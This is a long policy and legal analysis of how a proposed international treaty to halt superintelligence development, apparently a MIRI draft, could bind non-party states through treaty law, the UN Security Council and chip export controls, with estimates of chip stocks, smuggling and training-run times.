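| Article X: enter a suspected site within 24 hours | Not without its permission | It may refuse |
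| Article XII: sanctions and visa bans | Often, depending on the measure and existing treaties | Raises the cost of continuing |
| Article XII: sabotage, seizure, military strikes | Only with a separate legal ground, such as self-defense | Adds no right to attack it |
| Article XII: no reprisals against a member that attacks | Yes, unless a member owes it help | May deprive it of allies |

Article X also fails the test where it allows officials from a party to inspect people and vehicles leaving the site while a challenge inspection is pending. Members can agree to these searches on their own territory, but in a non-party's territory they would violate its sovereignty.

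The promise not to retaliate is valid between members. They agree that a proper Protective Action is not an act of aggression, but the target, its allies outside the treaty, the Security Council and an international court could still call it one. If a member had earlier promised to defend the target, the new treaty would not cancel that promise, and the member would have to break one commitment or the other.

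### "In violation" of a treaty it never joined

Article XII lets members act against a state, "whether a Party or a non-Party," that is pursuing ASI "in violation of" six named articles. But the duties in those articles fall only on parties, so a country that never joined cannot violate, for example, the training ceiling in Article IV.

On a strict reading, the clause could never apply to a non-party, although it expressly names non-parties. Scher and colleagues presumably meant "beyond the limits set in" those articles. On that reading, the clause gives members an agreed trigger, but it doesn't make it unlawful for a non-party to exceed the limits.

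When one state breaches a duty owed to another, the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful. For example, it might suspend a trade agreement until the breach ends. Members may take only ordinarily lawful measures against a country that has breached no duty. Article II treats any unauthorized training run above the limits as an attempt to build ASI. Members may agree to assume this, but no court would have to accept it as evidence against a non-party.

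The clause could avoid the contradiction by referring to activities that exceed the treaty's limits, whether or not the state is bound by those limits. This wording would make clear that any right to act against a non-party has to come from outside the treaty.

### Acceptance in writing, and the case of Taiwan

A state can take on a duty under a treaty without joining it. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention, the parties must intend the provision to create that duty, and the state must expressly accept the duty in writing, even if it has complied with the treaty for years without objection.

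A non-party might accept the training ceiling in exchange for chips but refuse the research ban. The Geneva case suggests that a court would hold it to the wording of its acceptance. Under Article 37, neither side could change the duty without the other's consent unless they had agreed otherwise. This would matter for the MIRI draft, which lets its Director-General change the training limits immediately, for thirty days, in an emergency. A non-party that had accepted a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would keep that ceiling unless its written acceptance also covered later changes.

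Taiwan is the most important candidate for such an arrangement, and Scher and colleagues offer its relation to the NPT as a model. The government in Taipei signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the UN. Their statement that Taiwan adheres to the treaty "without having signed it" is therefore not quite accurate. Taipei lost the seat in 1971, and Beijing declared the ratification void when it joined the NPT in 1992. IAEA inspections have continued under the three-way agreement with the United States.

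The nuclear precedent therefore began with a ratification, but a halt treaty would have no earlier ratification to build on. Taiwan would have to accept the new obligations, and Article 35 applies to a "third State," while most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state. A three-way contract avoids this problem. Taiwan would promise Washington and the coalition's inspectors what it would otherwise have promised as a party, and nobody would have to decide its status. Beijing would need to tolerate this contract, as it has tolerated Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, because it would hold a veto on the coalition's council.

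Despite inspections, Taiwan pursued a covert nuclear weapons effort until 1988, when American pressure ended it. The United States had leverage because Taiwan depended on it for security and nuclear supplies. Similar leverage would support a chip agreement because Taiwan's factories rely on foreign machines, and that dependence may matter more than the agreement's legal form.

### Consent under threat

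Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty procured by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. Suppose the coalition threatened to fire missiles at an outsider's data centers unless it accepted the training ceiling. If the strike would be unlawful, so would the threat, and the outsider could later declare its acceptance void. The MIRI draft could run into this problem because Scher and colleagues expect a state that has withdrawn from the treaty to negotiate separately if it wants to avoid Protective Actions.

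Economic pressure doesn't invalidate a country's consent to a treaty as the threat or use of force can. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a group of developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic pressure, but the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning it. A country that signs an AI treaty because it otherwise cannot buy chips has probably given valid consent.

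In practice, a threat of force may not matter much legally if the Security Council approves the outcome. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after the United States had threatened to strike it over a poison gas attack. The Council then required Syria to give up its chemical weapons, so Syria's duty no longer depended only on its decision to join the convention.

### States that sign, and states that leave

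A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has a limited duty under Article 18 not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. Racing to finish an ASI before then would surely breach this duty, but a training run slightly over the ceiling that repeated an existing model probably wouldn't. The state can end the duty by sending a letter saying it won't join, as the United States did in 2002 for the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

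Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it once the exit takes effect, but obligations and legal situations that arose while it was a member survive. Suppose a member of the MIRI coalition gave notice, ignored its duty to ship its chips abroad during the next twelve months, and then left. The training ceiling would no longer bind it, but it would remain responsible for having kept the chips. Members could therefore respond with countermeasures that would be unlawful against a country that had never joined.

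In Resolution 1887 (2009), the Security Council affirmed that a state that withdraws from the NPT remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. The Council had North Korea in mind. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea claimed in January 2003 that it needed to give only one more day, because it had suspended its 1993 notice one day before it would have taken effect. The other members have never settled whether or when North Korea left.

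A treaty can also keep some duties in force after a member withdraws, since Article 70 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides." The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves, and investors continued to bring claims against Italy after it left in 2016.

The MIRI draft makes a state that withdraws "subject to Protective Actions" but does not keep the training ceiling in force for it. One added sentence could extend the ceiling for twenty years after withdrawal. That wouldn't stop a determined government from racing to develop AI, but it would put that government in breach of the treaty, which the current draft does not do.

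Contracts could also cover the chips. Resolution 1887 encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve a right to take back material and equipment if the buyer left its safeguards agreement. A chip seller could ask for the same right. The contract would remain in force after withdrawal from the treaty, but enforcing it would still require physically recovering the chips.

### Customary law and states that object

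Article 38 also allows a treaty rule to become binding on non-parties as custom if states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it.

The leading case made it hard to bind a non-party through custom. West Germany had signed but not ratified a 1958 convention on the continental shelf, and Denmark and the Netherlands argued that its rule for drawing boundaries bound Germany anyway. The International Court of Justice disagreed in 1969. It accepted that custom can form quickly, but it required practice that was extensive and almost uniform, and that included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. For AI, those would be the states with the chips, so a custom against large training runs could hardly form without them.

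Custom outside a treaty also becomes harder to prove as more states join the treaty, as the American jurist Richard Baxter pointed out in 1970. If 180 countries obey a training limit because they have joined a treaty, their conduct is weak evidence of what they think the law requires of states that haven't. Numerical limits can become custom, as the twelve-mile limit of the territorial sea did, but the exact training limit is a poor candidate because an official could revise it overnight, which is not true of the twelve-mile limit.

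Even a new rule of customary law might not bind the one country that the coalition cares about. Under the persistent objector rule, a state is not bound by a customary rule if it clearly opposes the rule while it is forming and keeps opposing it. Norway benefited from this idea in its fisheries dispute with Britain, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1951. A government that wants to build ASI would surely object at once. The United States, Britain and France similarly objected in 2017, when they rejected any claim that the new treaty banning nuclear weapons could contribute to customary law.

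No state can opt out of peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide and slavery. States are nowhere near regarding building ASI as comparable to genocide, but if they came to, the ban would bind even non-parties that objected to it.

A better argument starts from the duty every state already has to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other countries. An arbitral tribunal applied this duty in 1941 to a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate also binds states outside the climate treaties. Under that opinion, if a non-party does not cooperate the way a member would, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies are adequate.

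Supporters of a halt could use that opinion to argue that if nearly every country accepted a limit on training, the limit might become the standard of reasonable care. A non-party that ignored it would then have to explain why its own precautions were good enough.

The climate opinion, however, relied on a scientific consensus, and there is no such consensus on AI risk. The duty is also only to take care, which requires much less than a ban would. A government could cite its safety tests and monitoring as evidence that it had taken care. If a state clearly breached the duty, other states could take countermeasures, or sue where a court had jurisdiction, but the breach would not by itself permit an attack.

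### Regimes said to bind everyone

Lawyers have sometimes argued that a few treaties create a status that every state must respect. In 1856, Russia promised France and Britain not to fortify the Åland Islands in the Baltic. A committee of jurists advised in 1920 that the promise still bound whoever held the islands, including newly independent Finland. The International Court of Justice used related reasoning about the UN in 1949. It held that fifty states, as the vast majority of the international community, had the power to create a legal person whose existence even non-members had to accept.

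The Antarctic Treaty is the closest model for a halt. Its twelve founding states reserved the continent for peaceful use and promised to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to prevent anyone from acting there against the treaty's principles. Malaysia criticized the arrangement at the UN in the 1980s as a club of rich countries, but joined in 2011.

These examples concern a particular place or the existence of an organization. The Antarctic powers had claims, bases and ships on the continent they were regulating, but the founders of a halt treaty would be regulating data centers inside other countries, where they have no such standing. When the UN's International Law Commission drafted the Vienna Convention, it considered an article on regimes valid for all states and left it out. Under the 1949 opinion, a non-party might have to accept that the coalition's technical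 body exists, but it would not have to obey that body.

### The dispute over the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court raises the same question about individuals. Under Article 12 of the Rome Statute, it can try a person for a crime committed on a member's territory, even if the person's country never joined. The United States objected from the start. David Scheffer, who led its delegation at the 1998 negotiations, argued that a treaty could not expose the citizens of a non-party to a court their government had rejected.

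Defenders of the International Criminal Court argue that the Rome Statute imposes no duty on the United States, which is not a party. They say any country may try a foreigner who commits a crime on its soil, and the members have only delegated part of that power to the court. Critics answer that delegating the power to an international court is different from using it at home, especially when the accused was carrying out government policy. The defenders have the better argument for ordinary suspects, because the members plainly had the power they delegated. Their argument is harder to make for serving heads of state, whom customary law protects from foreign national courts.

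Likewise, members of an AI treaty could prosecute engineers from a non-party who ran a banned training job in a data center in a member's territory. They might also be able to prosecute someone who rented the data center's chips from abroad, since part of the offense took place in the member's territory. ICC judges reasoned similarly in 2018 about the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar, a non-party, because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, a member.

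But the argument stops working when the engineers, the chips and the company are all in a country outside the treaty. Nothing happens on a member's territory until the system causes harm there, and by then the halt has failed.

In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that members explore widening the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to build ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth." The Rome Statute's own rules would limit the reach of such an amendment. If a party rejects an amendment that adds a new crime, the crime does not cover acts by that party's nationals or on its territory. When the parties added the crime of aggression, they also exempted acts by the nationals of non-parties and acts on their territory.

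Legal authority has not secured cooperation from non-parties. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, and Russia did not hand him over. The United States imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and again in 2025 over investigations of Americans and Israelis.

### What the Security Council can order

The Security Council can bind a country that refuses every other commitment to halt AI development. This is not really an exception to the third-state rule, because all 193 UN members consented when they joined the UN and agreed, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions.

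The UN Security Council must first decide, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that something is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, freezing assets or blocking communications. If it considers those inadequate, Article 42 allows military action, which in practice the Council authorizes willing states to carry out. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under any other treaty, and Article 30 of the Vienna Convention acknowledges this. If the Council ordered a chip embargo, the embargo would therefore override a conflicting treaty commitment to open trade.

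A few places fall outside this system because they are not UN members. Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-member states follow the Charter's principles as far as is necessary for peace. This duty falls on the UN, and lawyers disagree about whether the article can also bind a non-member directly. The question seldom matters now that nearly every state is a UN member, but it remains relevant to Taiwan.

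The Security Council can impose general rules on all states, as it did in Resolution 1540. It adopted the resolution unanimously in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. The resolution required every state not to support private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw attempts by such groups to get them, and to control exports of related materials. It named no country, had no end date, and applied to India, Israel and Pakistan, which had all refused to join the NPT.

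A UN Security Council resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 could require every government, including those that never signed the halt treaty, to ban private training runs above a ceiling, license chip exports and report large clusters. But Resolution 1540 dealt with private groups and left alone the arsenals of the three countries that had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which helped it to pass. An AI resolution that copied it too closely would stop a startup but not a state laboratory. Many governments have also been slow to pass the laws that Resolution 1540 requires.

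The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. It ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and meet the obligations of parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the treaty three years earlier. The resolution also banned trade in certain goods and froze assets.

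Scher and colleagues cite this resolution as precedent for a departed state "remaining subject to protective actions," but it doesn't support that claim. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the Charter, so its power did not depend on the NPT or on whether North Korea had left. It also confined itself to measures under Article 41 and authorized no attack. The resolution is precedent for a Council order, absent from the MIRI draft, that requires a non-party to observe the treaty's limits as if it were a party.

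North Korea disobeyed the binding order and carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017. The order also obliged other states to cut North Korea off, but enforcement depended on whether those states, especially its neighbors, were willing to comply, and on continued agreement among the great powers. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

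Any of the five permanent members can veto a Council decision of this kind. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed this problem with a mechanism called a snapback. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, lifted UN sanctions but provided that they would return thirty days after a participant reported serious non-compliance, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions.

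Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on August 28, 2025. In September, the Security Council rejected a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. It also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension, which won only four votes. The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans' notice had no legal effect because the Europeans had not kept their side of the deal and had skipped its dispute procedure. In October, the three countries declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. The Europeans had the stronger case on the text, since the resolution let any participant give notice and they had stayed in the deal. The United States had also tried to give notice in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and nearly every other Council member had refused to recognize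 it.

Iran is a party to the NPT, so its case does not show that a non-party can be bound, but the same sanctions mechanism could be used against one. The Security Council could adopt a chip embargo in advance that would take effect against any country a technical body found training above the limit, unless the Council voted to stop it. The permanent members would have to accept this only once, before anyone knew which country it would apply to. The events of 2025 suggest that a power that later regretted its vote might dispute that the sanctions had been validly triggered and keep trading, so automatic sanctions would avoid the veto without guaranteeing compliance.

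### Whether AI development could be a threat to the peace

The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the term broadly, to civil wars, terrorism and, in 2014, the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. In Resolution 1540, it treated the spread of a class of weapons as a threat without accusing any particular state. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal held in 1995 that the Council's discretion is wide but not unlimited.

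A finding that ASI development threatens the peace would fit within that practice. The Council has often acted to prevent harm, and a threat is by definition something that has not yet happened. This would answer a skeptic who objected that the danger from ASI is a forecast, whereas Ebola was already killing people and nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities. Persuading governments that the danger is real would be harder than drafting the legal language.

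An order from the Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto. The plan in the MIRI draft has the United States and China on the same side, which would remove two of the most likely vetoes. Russia, Britain or France could still block an order to protect itself or an ally. In 2021, Russia vetoed even a proposal by Ireland and Niger that the Council take more account of climate change in its work, although twelve members were in favor. When the Council is deadlocked, the General Assembly can recommend sanctions but cannot order them.

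The veto also means that the Council could never bind a permanent member against its will. The United States and China, the countries with the most chips, are both permanent members. If either left the treaty and raced to build ASI, it could veto every resolution on the matter.

### Objections to the Council as a lawmaker

Several governments disliked Resolution 1540 when it passed. India warned that the Council was taking on a lawmaking role the Charter had not given it. Critics add that Chapter VII was meant for particular crises and that fifteen governments should not write permanent rules for 193. Five of the fifteen can also block any measure against themselves. No court has regular authority to review the Council's actions, although in 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's version of a UN asset freeze because the people affected had no fair hearing.

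The Council's defenders answer that Articles 39 and 41 do not confine it to a single country or crisis. They add that treaties can take decades and that the most dangerous states can refuse to join. Even when all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four elected members. Resolution 1540 followed months of consultation, left existing treaties intact and let each government choose its own laws.

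That answer is convincing for a narrow order, such as one requiring every state to control chip exports and report large training runs. It is weaker for the whole MIRI draft, which would restrict research and last for decades. Other countries could reasonably suspect the two AI leaders of using the Council to preserve their own advantage. An order would be easier to defend if it gave complying countries access to chips and existing AI systems, and expired unless the Council renewed it. But with an expiry date, any permanent member could end the order by vetoing its renewal.

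## Withholding chips and services: how it works and where it leaks

Refusing to sell AI chips is the main peaceful measure in the MIRI draft against a country outside the treaty. It can work because so few companies can make them. Belfield counts just one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain. By comparison, 6 to 59 companies worldwide make each of the dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

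### From design to data center

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. Chip designers rely on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. A factory then prints the design onto silicon with a lithography machine, which projects tiny patterns of light. Printing the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it.

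TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the HBM market. TSMC and a few other companies package the processor and memory together, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build these packages into machines for data centers.

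| Step | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia; also AMD and Google | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| Lithography | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany |
| Other factory tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC; well behind it, Samsung, Intel and SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
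| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States |

A country that wants to make its own AI chips needs every step of the production process, so members can stop it by withholding any step that it cannot replace. Stopping the sale of finished chips requires wider membership, because a single chipmaking state outside the treaty could supply every other non-member.

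Taiwan would leave the largest gap if it stayed outside and made no separate arrangement with the coalition, because TSMC could keep making AI chips with the machines it already has. Members could still put pressure on Taiwan, since TSMC's factories need Dutch spare parts, American tools and Japanese chemicals, some of which keep for only a few months. The Netherlands is less of a risk than ASML's monopoly on EUV machines suggests, because Germany or the United States could hold up a sale. The machines contain German mirrors and a light source that ASML builds in San Diego. South Korea would matter most to a non-member that could make processors but not enough memory.

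China comes closest to that description. It has companies at nearly every step, though most are well behind the leaders, and it could sell chips to other outsiders. A working ban therefore needs the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and it will leak badly unless China joins too. Scher and colleagues suggest banning the production of new AI chips altogether if members cannot monitor chip factories or prevent smuggling.

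### How many chips a prohibited training run needs

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 chip trains with 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) and that half of its capacity goes to useful work, which gives about 10^15 operations per second. The length of a training run in seconds is then its total number of operations divided by 10^15 times the number of chips. At 16-bit precision, training would take twice as long.

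| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI draft's ceiling) | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | about 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | 58 days |

The last column corresponds roughly to the largest training runs of 2025. Scher and colleagues describe their settings as realistic but optimistic, so real runs would probably take somewhat longer.

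As the two columns suggest, withholding chips is a poor way to make outsiders obey the draft's ceiling but a much better way to keep them from the frontier. A country with 1,000 chips could exceed the ceiling in under two weeks, and hardly any embargo could keep every government below that number. But the same country would need 16 years to match a big 2025 training run.

A cluster of about 1,000 chips is also hard to find. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for locating clusters of 10,000 chips or more, somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000 and not useful for clusters of 100.

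### What happens to a stock after the supply stops

MIRI expects the chips in non-party countries to dwindle as they break down and become obsolete. But better training methods let the remaining chips do more. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year.

Failure rates are much lower than that. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 220 faults in the chips or their memory over 54 days, a rate equivalent to about 9% of the chips per year. Some of those chips probably worked again after repair. A state outside the treaty might lose more if it had no spare parts.

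If a share *f* of the chips fails each year and methods become *g* times as efficient, the effective size of the stock is multiplied by (1 − *f*) × *g* each year. With 9% failures and a threefold efficiency gain, it grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel that efficiency gain.

The threefold figure may overstate what an outsider with few chips would gain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found in 2025 that several of the most important innovations help more at larger scales. For small models, Gundlach's team could account for less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold by other researchers. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year.

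A research ban could do more than chip failures to limit what a state can do with the chips it already has. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in the same proportion, a threefold yearly gain from better methods would shrink to between about 1% and 12%. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 H100s, with 9% failing each year. It shows how many H100s using the original methods would match the surviving chips using the improved ones.

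| Yearly efficiency gain | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.5 million | 230 million |
| 1.5-fold | 47,000 | 225,000 |
| 12% (research effort at 10%) | 11,000 | 12,000 |
| 1% (research effort at 1%) | 6,600 | 4,300 |

The ten-year figure in the top row is best read as a warning that chip limits would become meaningless if the trend continued for long. In the bottom two rows, an embargo holds the outsider roughly where it was or slowly weakens it. A ban on chip sales therefore depends heavily on a ban on research.

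The estimate for the research ban is probably too optimistic. Many researchers now work on the same problems at once, so progress may slow less than effort does, and people in non-party countries would be free to continue their research. Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A non-party country short of human experts could then use some of its chips to run AI systems that do the research.

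### US export controls in late 2026

American export controls are the closest existing equivalent to a ban on selling chips to outsiders. They have covered AI chips since October 2022 and are meant to keep China behind the United States, while American companies remain free to train models of any size.

The United States both loosened and tightened its controls in 2026. In January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, replaced the presumption of denial for certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. The rule covers chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. It caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of shipments to American customers and requires the buyer to screen remote users.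 If Americans bought 200,000 H200s, China could buy 100,000, enough to complete a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP in about 58 days.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent them in other countries. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted these rentals. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts the number of embargoed countries at more than 20. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

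The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced.

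Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the US rental threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. The MIRI draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s. A company renting just under the US threshold could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

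These controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Yet DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first American rules. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million AI processor dies from TSMC through other companies, despite American rules meant to prevent it. A policy meant only to preserve a lead can tolerate leaks on that scale far better than a treaty meant to halt development could.

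### Chips that outsiders already have

Export rules cannot take back chips that a country already owns. In 2025, Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's capacity, so these shares are approximate.

If the United States and China both joined, about a tenth of the world's known AI computing capacity would be elsewhere, much of it in countries friendly to one or the other. If China stayed out, the share outside the treaty could be a quarter. In a world with 10 million H100-equivalents, a tenth would be a million, and a single country with 100,000 of them could repeat a large 2025 training run in two months.

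Members could offer to buy these chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments pay owners at home to hand over their hardware or move it to a monitored site, and the coalition could make the same offer abroad. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million. A government that wanted ASI would refuse, but one that had bought chips to run chatbots might well accept, especially if it could keep renting computing power from a member.

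### Smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling into China are large and uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Scher and colleagues put the likely total by late 2025 at 100,000 to one million H100s.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, now has a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 draws 700 watts, and its server, network and cooling roughly double that, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. As one cluster, they could complete a run of 5×10^26 FLOP in six days, but the chips are spread over many owners and sites.

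One suspected route to China runs through Southeast Asia. CyberScoop describes reports that the company Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone on to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats asked in November 2026 for records on the investigation in Singapore.

These figures describe smuggling into a country that has no reason to help stop it. If China joined a halt, its police and customs officers would be looking for the same chips, and the largest market for smugglers would close. The remaining buyers would be smaller, but they would also need fewer chips. A thousand H100s fit in 125 ordinary eight-chip servers, which together weigh about 16 tons and could be carried by a single cargo plane.

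Chips that report their own location would make smuggling harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a method in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay shows roughly where it is. The chip signs its answers with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so the method needs better protection against tampering than chips had in 2024, and chips already smuggled would lack that protection.

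### Rented chips

A company in a non-party country does not need to import chips if it can rent them over the internet. Members' data centers would have inspectors, so the leak is in data centers outside the treaty.

Demand for such rentals is evidently large. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled within about two weeks of the November rule. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home and running them overseas. That would be bad for a halt, because training is the activity that members most want to monitor.

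Customers can also split a job among providers. The American threshold adds up the computing power in a single data center or in several that operate as a linked whole. A customer who rented 500 chips from each of ten unrelated providers might stay below the threshold at each one. Training a single model over ordinary internet connections is slow and awkward, but researchers are getting better at it. Scher and Thiergart warn that this could let many data centers act as one, which is a main reason they would track individual chips instead of looking for large buildings.

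Another proposal is to limit how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but could not efficiently share a large training run with other groups. Members could impose such limits on chips they sell or rent to non-parties, if the hardware were secure enough to enforce them.

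### Chips made at home

China is the only country that might soon replace the whole supply chain with its own. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, makes processors for Huawei without EUV machines by exposing each layer several times with older ones. This method is slow and wastes more chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Memory also limits production, because Chinese companies have only begun to make the advanced kinds.

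Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, which the government was aiming for in 2028. Even if that took until 2030, it would still be well within a halt meant to last for decades. A plan that leaves China outside the treaty therefore cannot count on the embargo working for as long as the treaty lasts.

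Withholding chips is much more likely to work if China joins the treaty. Russian factories, for instance, make chips at around 65 to 90 nanometers, which was the leading edge about twenty years ago. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That seems right for the early years of a halt, if members also stop their engineers from building factories for non-members.

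### Published models and methods

By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released many of them for anyone to download. A state outside the treaty can keep copies forever and can train them further with much less computing power than it would need to train a new model from scratch.

The MIRI draft limits such training to 10^23 FLOP, but the limit binds only members. An outsider with 16 H100s could reach it in about 72 days. The danger depends on how good the published models are when the treaty starts, which is a strong reason to restrict their release early.

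Methods leak in the same way. In the study that Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters that small. But the other half needed more, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so an outsider with few chips would struggle to tell which of its discoveries would work at a larger scale.

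Members could prepare for steady improvement by lowering their limits every year. The worst case is a big discovery, which might come without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

### Rules that follow the product

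Members have direct authority over their own companies, and the United States has long claimed authority over some foreign companies too. Under its foreign direct product rule, a good made abroad is subject to American export law if the maker used certain American technology, software or tools. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses them, so the United States can forbid a Taiwanese company to sell chips made in Taiwan to a Chinese customer.

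The rule can be very effective. After the United States applied it to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying the company, one of its largest customers, within months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach to more products. But the rule works only if the manufacturer knows who its customer really is, and Huawei later obtained processors through other companies.

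The November 2026 rule goes further. American export law usually exempts foreign products whose American content is below a set share of their value, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption no longer applies to chips for the rental data centers that the rule targets. The rule also covers a later change of use, even by an owner who had no part in the original purchase. For example, a data center in Malaysia that bought chips to serve local banks would need an American license to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory.

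The main penalty is loss of future supply. A data center that was already serving such customers has 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The Bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status under American export rules. A halt coalition could use the same penalties against a non-party that let others train AI on its territory. They would work well against a business that needs new chips every few years, but poorly against a government that believed it could finish an ASI with the chips it had.

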